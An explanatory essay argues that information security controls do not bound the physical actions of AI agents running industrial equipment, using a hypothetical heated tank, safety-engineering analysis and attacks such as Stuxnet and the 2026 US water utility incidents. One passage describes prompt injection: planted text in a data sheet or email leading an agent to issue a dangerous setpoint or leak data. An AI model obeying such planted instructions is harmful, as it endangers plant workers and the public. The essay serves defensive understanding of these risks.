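# Why information security controls do not bound the physical actions of AI agents

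## How a digital command becomes a physical effect

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions. Many agents act only on data by editing files, sending messages or running programs. Others act on equipment through operational technology (OT), the programmable systems that monitor and control physical processes in factories, power plants, waterworks and buildings. Information security controls, such as passwords, access permissions and encryption, govern who may send a command to that equipment and whether the command arrives unaltered. They do not determine whether the resulting heat, pressure or movement is safe, which depends on the state of the machine and the devices that restrain it.

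The chain from command to effect is easier to follow with an example, a hypothetical closed tank that holds 1,000 kg of a watery liquid. The tank has a 50-kilowatt electric heater, a motor-driven stirrer, a drain valve and a thermometer. An AI agent runs it and must keep the liquid at 80 °C. A separate automatic cut-off, which engineers call a trip, has its own thermometer and cuts the heater's power if the temperature reaches 120 °C.

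### From the agent to the heater

The 80 °C that the agent sends is a setpoint, the value that a controller has to reach and hold. *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface* (Hofmann, Piechulek and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built to pass such a command ("Set temperature to 80 °C") from a language model to an industrial controller. The model receives the operator's sentence and a prompt that lists the name, address and data type of each machine variable. It then picks one of three tools: one reads a variable, one overwrites it, and one raises or lowers it by an amount or a percentage. Each tool is a Python function that the model can call through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to other software.

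The model supplies the arguments, here the variable's address and the number 80. The function then opens a connection over OPC UA, a communication standard for industrial equipment, and writes 80 into the memory of a programmable logic controller (PLC). A PLC is an industrial computer that reads sensors and drives actuators in a fixed cycle. An actuator, such as a valve, a motor or the tank's heater, turns a signal into a physical effect.

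So far the command has changed one number in a computer. Hofmann and colleagues scored their five language models on this step, comparing the values in the PLC with the expected ones after each of 50 commands. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes PLCs as the usual point where software collects readings and accesses the controls, with OPC UA linking them to higher-level software. On robots, the messaging system of ROS, a software framework for robotics, can do the same job.

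The test workstation was wired directly to the PLC. In a larger plant, the setpoint often passes first through supervisory software, which oversees many controllers from one place. In its 2023 *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, NIST, the US standards institute, describes a control centre that polls its field devices at fixed intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds, and sends them new setpoints as required. Engineers often sort these layers with the Purdue model, which numbers them from the equipment upward. The levels below are from *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies; the tank's parts are added here.

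| Level | Contents | For the tank |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Customer orders |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision | Production schedule, archive of past temperatures |
| 2 | Local supervision and operator screens | Software that passes 80 °C to the PLC |
| 1 | Local controllers | The PLC |
| 0 | Field devices | Thermometer, heater, stirrer motor, drain valve |

In December 2025, CISA and its partners placed predictive models at levels 0 to 3 and large language models typically at levels 4 and 5, where they might work on data exported from the plant. But an agent with a tool that writes to a PLC acts directly on level 1.

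The heating itself happens in the control loop, the repeating cycle of measurement, comparison and action that links a sensor, a controller and an actuator. In each cycle the PLC reads the thermometer, subtracts the reading from the setpoint and converts the difference, the error *e*, into heater power *u*. A common rule, proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, adds three terms:

*u* = *K*p · *e* + *K*i · ∫*e* d*t* + *K*d · d*e*/d*t*

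The first term responds to the present error, the second to the error that has built up over time, and the third to how fast the error is changing. Engineers tune the three constants to the process. NIST gives cycle times from milliseconds to minutes for such loops. With a setpoint of 80 °C, the error at 60 °C is 20 degrees and the heater runs at high power, which falls as the liquid nears 80 °C. No term in the formula represents what the tank can withstand. A setpoint of 180 °C produces a larger error and more power, and the loop is working correctly when it carries out that setpoint.

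An agent can also replace the PID rule. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) had a language model choose the heater power on a small laboratory rig with two heaters to hold an average temperature against a lasting disturbance. It did about as well as PID control. In their design, each proposal first runs in a simulation and must pass a rule-based check. If the model finds no valid move in a fixed number of tries, a conservative fallback program or a human operator takes over.

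### From the thermometer back to the agent

The temperature reading travels in the opposite direction to the command. The PLC stores the thermometer's signal as a variable, and the agent's read tool turns that variable into text for the model. The agent therefore relies on a report of the tank's temperature, which can be wrong.

*LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (Köhle, Anicic and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of AI agents controlling a simulated factory, with six machines around a conveyor belt. Each agent sees only a tool's name, its description and the form of its arguments, while the tool server holds the machine's network address. A tool call can report success even though nothing has moved. In one test, a stretch of the belt failed in this way, and the version with a central coordinating agent sent the workpieces around the blocked stretch in all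 ten runs, even though the software had no pre-written fault handling. But the simulation sent the agents an event after each change of state, and a real plant's sensors are likely to give a less clear view.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) gives an example of the difficulty in its guidance on control systems for hazardous plants. If a stirrer loses its blades, a speed sensor on the shaft still shows normal speed. HSE advises measuring torque instead, which reveals the loss.

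### Security and safety

Security specialists protect three properties of information. Confidentiality means that only authorised people and programs can read it. Integrity means that nobody can improperly change or destroy it, and that it comes from its stated source. Availability means that authorised users can reach it promptly and reliably. For the tank, confidentiality keeps the recipe from outsiders, integrity ensures that the agent's value of 80 arrives unchanged, and availability ensures that the agent can reach the PLC when it has something to send. All three properties concern information and the systems that carry it. For example, the US federal standard *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* defines a loss of confidentiality as the unauthorised disclosure of information.

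CISA and its partners use these terms to distinguish security from safety. In their guidance, security means ensuring these properties for information and information systems. Safety means physical safety where operational technology (OT) controls something that can hurt people or damage property, such as a dam, a wastewater plant or automated road traffic. They treat "functional safety" as a synonym for safety, which is a little loose, because the international standard IEC 61508 uses that term for safety that depends on electrical or programmable systems working correctly. For example, a thicker wall would make a tank safer without adding functional safety.

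A security breach doesn't always cause physical harm. A stranger who reads the tank's temperature log has breached confidentiality but hurt nobody. Safety can also fail without a security breach. When Hofmann and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5 to lower a motor's speed by 10, it left out the minus sign and raised the speed by 10. Another model carried out an increase of 20 twice. The wrong numbers came from an authorised program, arrived intact and had the correct data type. The five models tested, all from 2025, got between 90 and 98 percent of commands right, and newer ones may well do better.

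Security and safety can also conflict. NIST notes that OT operators typically rank integrity and availability above confidentiality, and safety above all three, and it rejects any security measure that impairs safety. For instance, a plant's access controls should not slow down an operator in an emergency.

### Irreversible effects, time and state

An administrator can often restore a corrupted file from yesterday's copy, and can usually reboot an office server without much harm. Rebooting a plant's controllers may disrupt the process they run, which NIST lists among the differences between IT and industrial control systems. Engineers can also restore a PLC's program from a backup, but a backup cannot repair a burst tank or a burned hand. Smaller effects last as well. Hofmann and colleagues later moved their agent to a machine that sprays polymer onto bundles of wire, where correcting the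 speed setting does not change the coat already applied.

Timing matters because a process continues while software computes. If the tank's heater sticks at full power and no heat escapes, the liquid warms at a rate of

d*T*/d*t* = *P* / (*m* · *c*)

where *P* is the heater's power, *m* the mass of liquid and *c* its specific heat, about 4.2 kilojoules per kilogram per degree for water. With 50 kilowatts and 1,000 kg that comes to 0.7 degrees a minute, so the climb from 80 to 120 °C takes about 56 minutes. A slow agent, or a person on the other side of the site, has time to step in. Many processes allow far less. CISA and its partners warn that AI systems may miss the strict timing requirements of OT, and that where AI directly influences control, trouble can grow before operators notice it. Vyas and Mercangöz capped their model at 512 tokens (word fragments) a turn to keep its delay within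 real-time bounds.

The same "heater on" command can also have different effects depending on the state of the process. If someone has drained the tank to 100 kg, the heater warms the liquid ten times as fast, and the liquid reaches 120 °C in under six minutes. If the liquid falls below the thermometer, the PLC measures the air above it and may keep heating. Reactions that give off heat are even harder to control. HSE describes how a broken stirrer can weaken the cooling and set off a runaway reaction, in which the heat of the reaction speeds it up further. Switching off the heater may then be too late.

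In Köhle and colleagues' factory, a program checks the current state and removes from each agent's list any tool that makes no physical sense at that moment, so an agent cannot order an inspection before a workpiece is in the inspection machine. The check rules out impossible steps, but it can still allow dangerous ones, because identifying those requires knowledge of the machine's physical limits.

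### Control and protection

Process plants usually have two systems, one for control and one for protection. The control system keeps the process within its normal operating limits. For the tank, the agent, the supervisory software, the PLC and the heater loop make up this system and together hold the temperature at 80 °C. The protection system only monitors during normal running. If the process crosses a set limit, the protection system brings it to a safe state, a condition that prevents harm. The tank's safe state is "heater off", and the trip at 120 °C enforces it. A reaction that makes its own heat may also need measures such as emergency cooling or the injection of a chemical inhibitor.

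HSE treats the two systems differently when it assesses risk. Companies install control systems mainly for economic reasons, and HSE counts their failure among the ways an accident begins. For an ordinary control system, a company may claim no better than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about one in 11 years. Each failure can place a demand on the protection system, meaning an event that requires it to act. Suppose every failure does, and the tank's trip fails on one demand in a hundred. The tank then overheats past 120 °C about once in 1,100 years. If an agent drove the tank to 120 °C once a year, it would overheat about once a century, even though the trip was no less reliable.

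The multiplication is valid only if the two systems are independent, meaning that no single fault can disable both. A control system and a trip that share a thermometer, a power supply or a cable route can fail together, and HSE expects designers to define how they have prevented this. An AI agent that runs a process is part of the control system. In guidance written when parts of IEC 61508 were still drafts, HSE called direct process control by a learning system "novel" and asked for an assessment of the risks.

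A trip is an example of an actuation-level safeguard, a device or program that constrains what an actuator does, whoever sent the command. There are four kinds. An interlock blocks or stops an action unless stated physical conditions hold, as when a level switch keeps the heater off until the heater is submerged. A limit caps the size, speed, rate of change or force of an action, for instance by refusing any setpoint above 95 °C. A safety instrumented system uses its own sensors, logic and actuators to bring a process to a safe state, as the tank's trip does at 120 °C. Its logic often runs on a specially certified safety PLC. A command filter is software that checks a controller's proposed commands against a model of safe states and changes or replaces unsafe ones before they reach the actuator.

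## What security controls check, and what they leave unchecked

Suppose the tank is at 80 °C and its operator gives the agent a new recipe that calls for 180 °F, or about 82 °C. The agent overlooks the unit and writes 180 into the PLC's setpoint variable, which is in degrees Celsius. The command passes five common security controls on its way to the PLC.

| Control | Question it answers | Result for the setpoint of 180 °C |
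|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Is the sender who it claims to be? | Yes. The agent presents its own valid certificate. |
| Authorisation | May this sender write to this variable? | Yes. Setting the temperature is the agent's job. |
| Encryption and integrity checks | Could anyone read or alter the message on the way? | No. The PLC receives exactly 180. |
| Network segmentation | May traffic pass from this part of the network to that one? | Yes. A firewall rule allows the agent's connection. |
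| Logging | Who did what, and when? | The log shows the agent, the variable, the value and the time. |

All five controls have worked, and the heater runs at full power. After about 56 minutes the liquid reaches 120 °C, where the separate trip should shut off the heater. If the trip fails, the PLC keeps heating the liquid towards 180 °C.

The same controls would have stopped a stranger with no certificate, a computer on the office network, or someone who changed 80 to 180 in transit. They allow or block a message based on facts such as its origin, its route and whether it has changed, without taking a reading from the tank.

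Stronger versions of these controls still don't check whether a command is physically safe. For messages that cross an untrusted part of the network, NIST recommends exploring cryptographic checks such as digital signatures, which reveal any change to the content. It accepts a physically protected cable as a substitute because many older devices cannot encrypt. Either measure guards against changes to the number 180 in transit, but not against 180 being the wrong number to send.

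Segmentation can do more if the link to the AI system is one-way, because the agent then cannot write a setpoint at all. CISA and its partners prefer such designs, which push data out of the plant's network to the AI system and leave the AI no standing connection back in. But an operator who wants the agent to run the tank has to open a path for its commands, and that path also carries the setpoint of 180.

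CISA and its partners also want operators to log an AI system under its own identity, separate from those of people and other machines. An investigator could then trace the 180 to the agent, but the agencies warn that language models are often opaque, so their reasons are hard to audit. A log prevents harm only if a person or an alarm acts on it in time. The time available depends on how full the tank is, and a nearly empty tank may not leave enough.

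### Unsafe control actions

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering, starts from the state of the process, which security controls leave unchecked. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains how to use it. Older methods of hazard analysis look for components that might fail and combine the probabilities of those failures. STPA also covers accidents in which every component works as specified but the components are dangerous in combination.

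One of the handbook's examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that had to shut down its descent engines as soon as it touched the ground. Sensors on its landing legs detected touchdown, but they also normally produced false signals when the legs unfolded. The software's requirements did not mention this, so the software treated a false signal as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. The shutdown command came from the right computer and would have been correct after touchdown.

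Leveson and Thomas define an unsafe control action as one that leads to a hazard in a particular context and under worst-case conditions. A hazard is a system state that can end in a loss, such as an overheated tank. Their main example is an aircraft's automatic brake, which is needed after landing but dangerous during take-off. Whether the brake command is unsafe is "impossible to assess without considering the context". They point out that engineers would never have included a command in the design if it were unsafe in every context.

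The handbook lists four ways in which a control action can be unsafe. The examples for the tank are added here.

| Type | Example for the tank |
|---|---|
| Not given | The liquid falls below the heater and the agent does not switch the heater off. |
| Given, and causes a hazard | The agent sets 180 °C, or sets 80 °C when the tank is almost empty. |
| Given too early, too late or out of order | The agent starts the heater before the stirrer, in a mixture that needs stirring to spread the heat. |
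| Held too long or stopped too soon | The agent stops the stirrer while a reaction is still giving off heat. |

Leveson and Thomas call these four types provably complete, though each can be subdivided. For example, a command that causes a hazard may never be safe in that context, or it may have the wrong size or direction. Hofmann and colleagues' tests produced errors of both size and direction. The last type applies only to actions that continue over time. A setpoint is a single write that stays in force until the next one, so an analyst would describe "180 °C held too long" as a lower setpoint sent too late.

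Security controls help least when the agent fails to act. If it never sends the "heater off" command, there is no message to authenticate, encrypt or log. Availability means only that the command would have got through if the agent had sent it.

A full description of an unsafe control action has five parts: the source, the type, the command, the context and the resulting hazard. For example, the AI agent (source) gives (type) a setpoint of 80 °C (command) while the tank is almost empty (context), and the tank overheats (hazard). Authentication checks the source, and authorisation checks whether that source may give that command. The danger here comes from the context, which none of the five controls checks.

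Leveson and Thomas deliberately keep an unsafe action on the list even when a safeguard exists, because the safeguard may fail or may not suit the situation. On this view, the trip at 120 °C does not justify letting the agent send 180 °C.

Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, extended the method to security under the name STPA-Sec. Working from the top down, a team of security, operations and domain experts identifies the vulnerable states that lead to losses, then looks for ways to keep the system out of them. The team considers deliberate attacks at the end, as further reasons why an unsafe command might occur. Other security analyses often start with who might attack and how they would get in.

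Suppose the PLC keeps heating because it reads 60 °C when the liquid is at 110 °C. The thermometer may have failed, or someone may have forged the reading, as the Stuxnet malware did while damaging Iranian centrifuges. The trip has its own thermometer, so it cuts the heater in both cases. This is a good reason to choose safeguards by the harm they prevent, whatever the cause.

Intent still matters for estimating how often the harm will occur. An attacker can forge the reading and disable the trip at the same time, while random faults rarely cause both failures together. The earlier estimate of one overheating in about 1,100 years therefore does not apply when an attacker targets both.

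### Why AI agents widen the gap

Checking identity works fairly well for a conventional control program. Its engineers wrote the rules that produce its commands and tested them in advance, so knowing which program sent a command also gives a rough idea of what the command will be. An AI agent composes each command anew from its input text. CISA and its partners note that developers of language models usually build in some randomness, so the same input can produce different outputs. The agent's certificate still proves which program sent the command, but knowing the sender is much less useful for predicting the command.

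A command based on a model error, such as confusing Fahrenheit with Celsius, therefore reaches the heater with valid credentials. Language models can also hallucinate, producing plausible but false information. For this reason, CISA and its partners conclude that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. Yet an agent that chooses a setpoint can make a safety decision that nobody has labelled as one.

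The agent can also misread a goal. If an operator tells it to finish the batch by five o'clock, it might raise the temperature to speed up the reaction, which would meet the deadline but leave less margin before a runaway reaction. The operator assumed the agent would keep the usual temperature, but no access rule contains that assumption.

The third route is prompt injection, in which someone plants an instruction in material that a model reads as data, and the model follows it. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that an injection that makes a chatbot produce misleading text can make an agent with tools run unauthorised code, leak data or take irreversible actions in the real world. The survey cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft has since patched. A specially written email could make the assistant expose sensitive data without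 the user clicking anything.

EchoLeak put data at risk, but the same weakness in the tank's agent could let planted text change how the agent heats the tank. The text might be in a supplier's data sheet or a maintenance note. Whoever wrote it would not need an account on the plant's network, because the agent has one. The PLC would receive an intact message from an authorised sender, and encryption would protect the injected 180 just as it protects any other value.

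Prompt injection is a security failure, and CISA and its partners list it among the cybersecurity risks specific to AI. Better screening of what the agent reads should make it rarer. A unit error or a misread goal involves no intruder, so keeping intruders out does not prevent it. In all three cases the programmable logic controller (PLC) receives the same kind of command, and a limit in the PLC would stop it whatever the cause.

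Agents also work in many steps, and Qi and colleagues warn that a small early error can grow into a serious action later. If the agent misreads the tank as full at the start of a batch, each later command may be consistent with that mistake. An operator who reviews the commands one by one would see a sensible sequence for a full tank.

### What security standards do cover

A security engineer could object that all this describes office security, and that industrial security has dealt with physical harm for years. The objection has merit, because integrity and availability are security properties, and losing either can wreck a plant. NIST's guide, SP 800-82, repeats an official example in which a power plant's managers assign the highest impact level to a loss of integrity or availability in its sensor data and mark confidentiality as not applicable.

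The guide also offers a scale for rating injuries and other consequences, based on ISA/IEC 62443, a series of security standards for industrial control systems. A death on site counts as high impact, a major injury as moderate and an injury that needs first aid as low. The scale also covers neighbours and the environment. NIST suggests including cyberattacks in the hazard studies that process engineers already carry out. It tells assessors to account for devices that work without software, such as pressure relief valves, gauges and hand-operated valves. Under one of its security controls, the owner chooses the state in which equipment fails, because a valve that fails closed could cut off cooling.

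NIST may add guidance on AI. In a consultation open until 23 February 2026, it proposed expanding the guide's coverage of several technologies, including AI and machine learning.

Some specialists go further and make security a condition of safety. StJohn-Green and Wetherill (2019) argue in *If it is not (cyber) secure, it is not safe* that networked digital technology brings risks that existing safety analysis cannot handle. An attack on a safety system can invalidate the whole case for believing that a plant is safe. They are right about the tank, because anyone who can change the trip's threshold from 120 to 200 °C can in effect remove the trip.

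So safety depends on security, but security is not enough. The setpoint of 180 °C is wrong for the process, yet its integrity is intact because nobody has improperly changed it. Broadening "integrity" to include "correct for the process" would make the error a security failure, but somebody would still have to work out which values are correct for a full tank, a half-empty one and a tank with a broken stirrer.

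The scale of consequences has a similar limit, because it grades possible harm to help the owner decide how strongly to protect the system. A high rating for the tank might lead to stricter authentication, closer monitoring and more isolation between networks, but the agent's command would pass all of them. The relief valve is different because it responds to the pressure itself. However, it is safety equipment, which the security assessment takes into account but does not replace. NIST describes safety assessments as mainly concerned with the physical world and security assessments with the digital world, but says the two can overlap significantly in OT.

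### Least privilege

The strongest argument that security controls can bound an agent's physical actions rests on least privilege, the rule that each user or program gets only the permissions its task requires. If the account used by the tank's agent has no permission to open the drain valve, the agent cannot drain the tank through that account. This holds whether the attempt results from a model error, a misread goal or an injected instruction. Qi and colleagues apply the principle to an agent's calls to software, computer systems and robots, and some laboratories issue tiered access keys for their instruments.

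Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM-Based Security Pattern Selection for IoT Systems*, tested a related idea on network gateways, the computers that connect smart devices to a wider network. Language models responded to an attack by proposing defences from a fixed list of ten, which included blocking an address and splitting the network. A conventional program then made the final choice, rejecting anything off the list, any combination of defences that conflicted and any that needed more computing resources than the gateway could spare.

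In tests with replayed attack traffic and workloads of 500 and 1,000 decisions, every combination of actions that the system activated was free of conflicts and within the resource limits. Manipulated input could still change what the models proposed, but it could not add an action to the fixed list of ten. The list accounts for only part of this result, because the program also had to compare each proposal with the gateway's available capacity at that moment to stay within the resource limits. The experiment involved no machinery, but a list of permitted actions for the tank would also need a check of the tank's current state.

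A little notation makes the reason clear. Let *P* be the set of commands that the agent has permission to send, and *S*(*x*) the set of commands that are safe when the tank is in state *x*. Ordinary permissions fix *P* in advance. For them to guarantee safety on their own, every permitted command would have to be safe in every state that the tank can reach:

*P* ⊆ ⋂ₓ *S*(*x*)

Any heater power up to 50 kilowatts is safe for a time when the tank is full and cool, but the heater must be off when the tank is empty. An agent restricted to commands that are safe in both states could only turn the heater off, so it could not do its job. The owner therefore has to permit some commands that are dangerous in some states, and something other than the permission has to prevent their use in those states.

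Finer permissions reduce the problem but do not remove it. The owner could let one agent control the heater and another control the drain, so that neither could empty the tank and then heat it. But if the other agent drained the tank, or a person drained it by hand, the heating agent could still switch on the heater, and both agents would have stayed within their permissions.

### Checks on command values

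Security and safety engineering both use checks on the value of a command. NIST's catalogue of security controls includes input validation, which a security engineer might use to reject text in a numeric field. A process engineer might want the PLC to refuse any setpoint above 95 °C. The same few lines of code can do both, and the 95 °C limit stops the setpoint of 180 whether it came from a unit error or an injected instruction. CISA and its partners likewise advise operators to set safe operating bounds for OT devices, and suggest error-checking to keep an agent's output within the expected range.

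The 95 °C limit has to come from someone who knows the tank's pressure rating and how its contents behave when hot. Security staff can then make sure that nobody changes it without permission. NIST recommends that control engineers, system operators and security professionals work as one team, and none of them could set and protect a setpoint limit alone.

If the check is in the Python function that the agent calls, it blocks a value of 180 from the agent but not from an operator's screen or another program. A check in the PLC can apply to every sender.

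A fixed temperature range doesn't account for the state of the tank. The PLC would reject a command to heat to 180 °C but accept one for 80 °C, even if the tank were almost empty. Catching the second command requires an interlock that checks the liquid level and keeps checking it while the heater runs.

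## Attacks that did their damage through commands

The setpoint of 180 °C was a mistake, but attackers have also damaged equipment by giving it harmful commands. The best-documented case is Stuxnet, malware that interfered with centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in the late 2000s. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) reconstructs the attack from the malware's code and Iranian television footage of the plant. Langner, a specialist in the security of industrial control systems, treats Stuxnet as a US operation, as officials had described it to the *New York Times* in 2012.

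### Stuxnet

Langner divides the attack into three layers. Stuxnet spread through ordinary computers, changed the behaviour of industrial controllers, and did its damage in the physical process those controllers ran. The weak point of that process was the centrifuge rotor, a thin-walled metal tube that spins uranium gas at about 63,000 revolutions a minute. Too much gas pressure or speed can break the rotor, and Stuxnet had a separate payload (the part of malware that does the harm) for each.

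The pressure payload came first. It acted on the plant's Cascade Protection System, which kept the plant running even though Iran's outdated centrifuges broke often. When a centrifuge began to vibrate, the system closed the valves around it so that staff could replace it. Isolating several centrifuges in one group raised the gas pressure in the rest, so each group also had an exhaust valve to release the excess.

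The payload closed the normal gas outlets and kept the exhaust valves shut, so the pressure rose as gas continued to flow in. Meanwhile, the control room's screens and alarm software received a recording of earlier, normal readings.

The equivalent for the tank would be malware in its trip. The trip acts only in an emergency, though, while the system at Natanz operated its valves every time a centrifuge failed. A single controller could handle the valves and pressure sensors of 984 centrifuges. Anyone who took it over could raise the pressure and prevent its release, so the plant had no independent protection against that controller. Langner adds that protection systems often run on the same hardware as production controllers. Safety systems have extra features to handle faults, but nobody designed them to withstand an attacker, and the Triton attack on a safety controller later confirmed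 this weakness.

By 2009 the attackers had switched to a new payload that changed the speed of the centrifuges' motors about once a month. In one 15-minute run, it commanded the motors to spin at 84,600 revolutions a minute. In the next, which lasted 50 minutes, it commanded them to slow almost to a stop and then return to normal speed. Slowing down and speeding up again takes a centrifuge's rotor through certain speeds at which it vibrates strongly and can break.

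The danger of the higher speed follows from a simple formula. In a thin spinning tube, the stress in the wall is

σ = ρ · *v*²

where ρ is the density of the metal and *v* the speed of the wall. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, put the wall speed at 334 metres a second in normal running and 443 at the highest speed that Stuxnet commanded. The stress would therefore rise by about 76 percent. They give the aluminium rotor's limit as roughly 440 to 450 metres a second, though 15 minutes may have been too short for the rotors to reach full speed. According to Langner, the motors could run at up to 100,000 revolutions a minute. The command was thus within the motor's range and dangerous only because of the rotor attached to it.

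During the speed attack, Stuxnet's payload suspended the controller's regular program, so the speeds stored in the controller's memory stopped updating. Any screen that read them would have shown the last normal values, which looked right because the speed is normally constant. Many accounts say that Stuxnet also played back recorded readings during this attack, which Langner calls a misconception. He thinks experienced staff could still have heard 164 centrifuges slow down and start again if they had taken off their ear protection.

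The speed payload did not interfere with the Cascade Protection System, so if rotors broke, the system could still isolate them and release the excess gas until too many had failed. Langner takes this as evidence that the attackers did not want to wreck the plant at once. The pressure payload also monitored the centrifuges closely and stopped before the gas could solidify. Solidification would have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges and exposed the attack. Langner thinks the attackers aimed to wear out the centrifuges early and leave Iran's engineers puzzled about the cause.

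The number of centrifuges Stuxnet broke is unknown. Albright and colleagues estimated from reports by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects the plant, that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. That was more than a tenth of the 8,692 installed at the peak. Officials close to the IAEA put ordinary breakage at up to 10 percent a year, or about 220 centrifuges in three months, so it probably does not explain all the replacements.

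Albright and colleagues called Stuxnet a "reasonable explanation" for the losses. They also considered faulty manufacturing as a cause, and could not confirm that the plant used the types of motor drive that Stuxnet searched for. The plant's output of enriched uranium rose over the same months. Iran's president admitted problems with a limited number of centrifuges, while the head of the country's atomic energy organisation said the malware had done no harm.

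Langner is more cautious about the outcome and accepts that the problems in the IAEA's reports could have had a completely different cause. No public information shows how many controllers the malware infected. Although the code is good evidence of what the attackers tried to do, it is therefore weak evidence of how much damage they did.

### Integrity and secrecy

The Stuxnet attackers breached integrity by changing the controllers' programs and, in the pressure attack, replacing true readings with false ones. Perfect integrity protection would have stopped Stuxnet, but not the setpoint of 180 °C, which reached the PLC intact.

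Confidentiality probably failed as well. The payloads fitted the plant so closely that the attackers must have known its design in detail, and Langner argues that they could not have learned this from the plant's network traffic and computers alone. He also thinks they tested the malware on a working set of centrifuges with real uranium gas. Albright and colleagues point out that, if Natanz was the target, the attackers knew things about its equipment that even the IAEA did not. Some of the plant's layout was public, because Iranian television had shown the control screens.

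The later version of Stuxnet also carried stolen digital certificates. A software company signs its programs with a secret key, and the certificate lets Windows check the signature. The stolen credentials let the malware pass as a genuine driver, a program that connects an operating system to a device. Windows checked the signature correctly, but the check could not detect that someone else was using the company's key.

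The stolen plans and keys helped the attackers reach the centrifuges and learn what would harm them, but the theft alone would not have damaged the rotors. Commands to valves and motors caused the damage, and the same commands from a faulty program would have strained the rotors just as much.

Some of the equipment had safeguards that acted on the machine itself, but Albright and colleagues report that the speed payload sent commands to switch off the motor drives' warnings and safety controls. A speed limit is little use against someone who has taken over the controller if the controller can switch it off. A limit that the controller could not change would have stayed in force during the attack.

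### Air gaps, antivirus and patches

After Stuxnet was discovered in 2010, common advice was to isolate industrial networks from the internet, install antivirus software and apply security patches. Langner argues that this advice misunderstands the attack. Isolation, often called an air gap, did not keep Stuxnet out, because contractors with permission to enter the plant probably carried it in on their laptops and USB sticks.

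Antivirus software looks for malware that its makers already know, and Stuxnet was custom-built. Someone submitted a sample of an early version to an online scanning service in 2007, but the industry did not recognise it as malware until six years later. Patches repair programming errors, but on the controllers Stuxnet mostly used features that worked as intended. For example, engineers need to load new programs onto a controller, so the manufacturer cannot simply remove that ability.

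In August 2010, Iran's telecommunications provider blocked the servers through which the attackers monitored and updated Stuxnet, but this did not end the attack. According to Langner, the malware then ran on its own, and the attackers had no technical means of removing it from the controllers. A security team can stop new commands by blocking their sender, but someone still has to undo the commands already in place.

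Access controls are still useful. Langner himself calls separating networks "a good thing per se", and his history of Stuxnet suggests that losing access set the attackers back considerably. Someone had to bring the early version to a computer used for programming the controllers. The newer version could spread by itself and had previously unknown ways of breaking into Windows, from which he infers that the attackers had lost their earlier route. Those additions made it much easier to notice, and a small Belarusian antivirus company found it after it had been circulating for at least a year.

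Access controls should work better against attackers with less money and patience, but attackers who don't mind being noticed can also spend less. Langner estimates that well over half of Stuxnet's development cost went into hiding the attack. He expected imitators to prefer many similar, easily reached sites to a single well-guarded one, since plants in the same industry tend to buy from the same few suppliers. He also expected ready-made tools to lower the skill required. In 2026, AI agents moved equipment in an isolated test by the US consulting firm Booz Allen.

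### Maroochy Shire and a German steel mill

An attack on a physical process doesn't need a government's resources. In early 2000, sewage pumps in Maroochy Shire, in Queensland, Australia, stopped when they should have been running, and alarms failed to reach the central computer. Hundreds of thousands of litres of raw sewage ran into parks, waterways and the grounds of a hotel. Queensland's courts established that a former employee of the contractor that installed the control system had been sending commands to the pumping stations by radio. The local council had turned him down for a job. He was sentenced to two years in prison.

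He already knew the system from his work, so he did not have to steal its design. A control that checked who was sending each radio command might well have stopped him after he left the contractor, but it would not have stopped the same commands a few months earlier, when working on the system was his job.

The German case is harder to interpret. In its 2014 report on IT security, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) described an attack on an unnamed steel mill. The attackers entered through the office network and moved from there into the production network, where control components began to fail more and more often. As a result, staff could not shut down a blast furnace in a controlled way, and the plant suffered massive damage.

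The BSI said the attackers had detailed knowledge of industrial controls and production processes, but it did not publish the commands they sent. The attackers may have intended to damage the furnace, or the damage may have been a side effect of the failing controls. Either way, the furnace needed an orderly shutdown and did not get one. Leveson and Thomas call this kind of unsafe control action "not given".

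### The 2026 attacks on US water systems

The attacks on US water utilities in July 2026 fit Langner's expectation that attackers would choose many similar, easily reached targets. In an alert on 30 July, CISA (2026) reported a significant increase in attacks on PLCs that anyone could reach over the internet. The attackers changed passwords and network addresses, which locked operators out of their equipment. Some utilities had to tell residents to boil their water, and some had to run their systems by hand for a sustained period.

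*Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), a warning from the FBI and the US Environmental Protection Agency, describes incidents at utilities in at least seven states since 27 July. The effects included flooding and a loss of water pressure. Low pressure can be a health risk because untreated groundwater may seep into the pipes.

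By 6 August the number of states had reached at least a dozen, according to CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps*. Later that month CISA said attackers had targeted more than 100 internet-exposed systems in the water sector during July, as reported in TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*. This was the first public federal count for this wave, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). Not all of the targeted systems suffered harm. The country has more than 150,000 water systems.

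Minnesota was among the worst affected states. PolitiFact reports that the state's IT agency counted more than 30 community water systems hit on 26 and 27 July. NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* describes the attack on one of them, in Braham, a town of about 1,700 people. On a Monday morning, an operator found that the treatment plant's pump had stopped. The town drew on stored water and asked residents to use less, and workers restored the flow within a couple of hours by controlling the pump manually. According to Fortune (2026), the town said the attack had shut down the well and the treatment plant but had not affected water quality.

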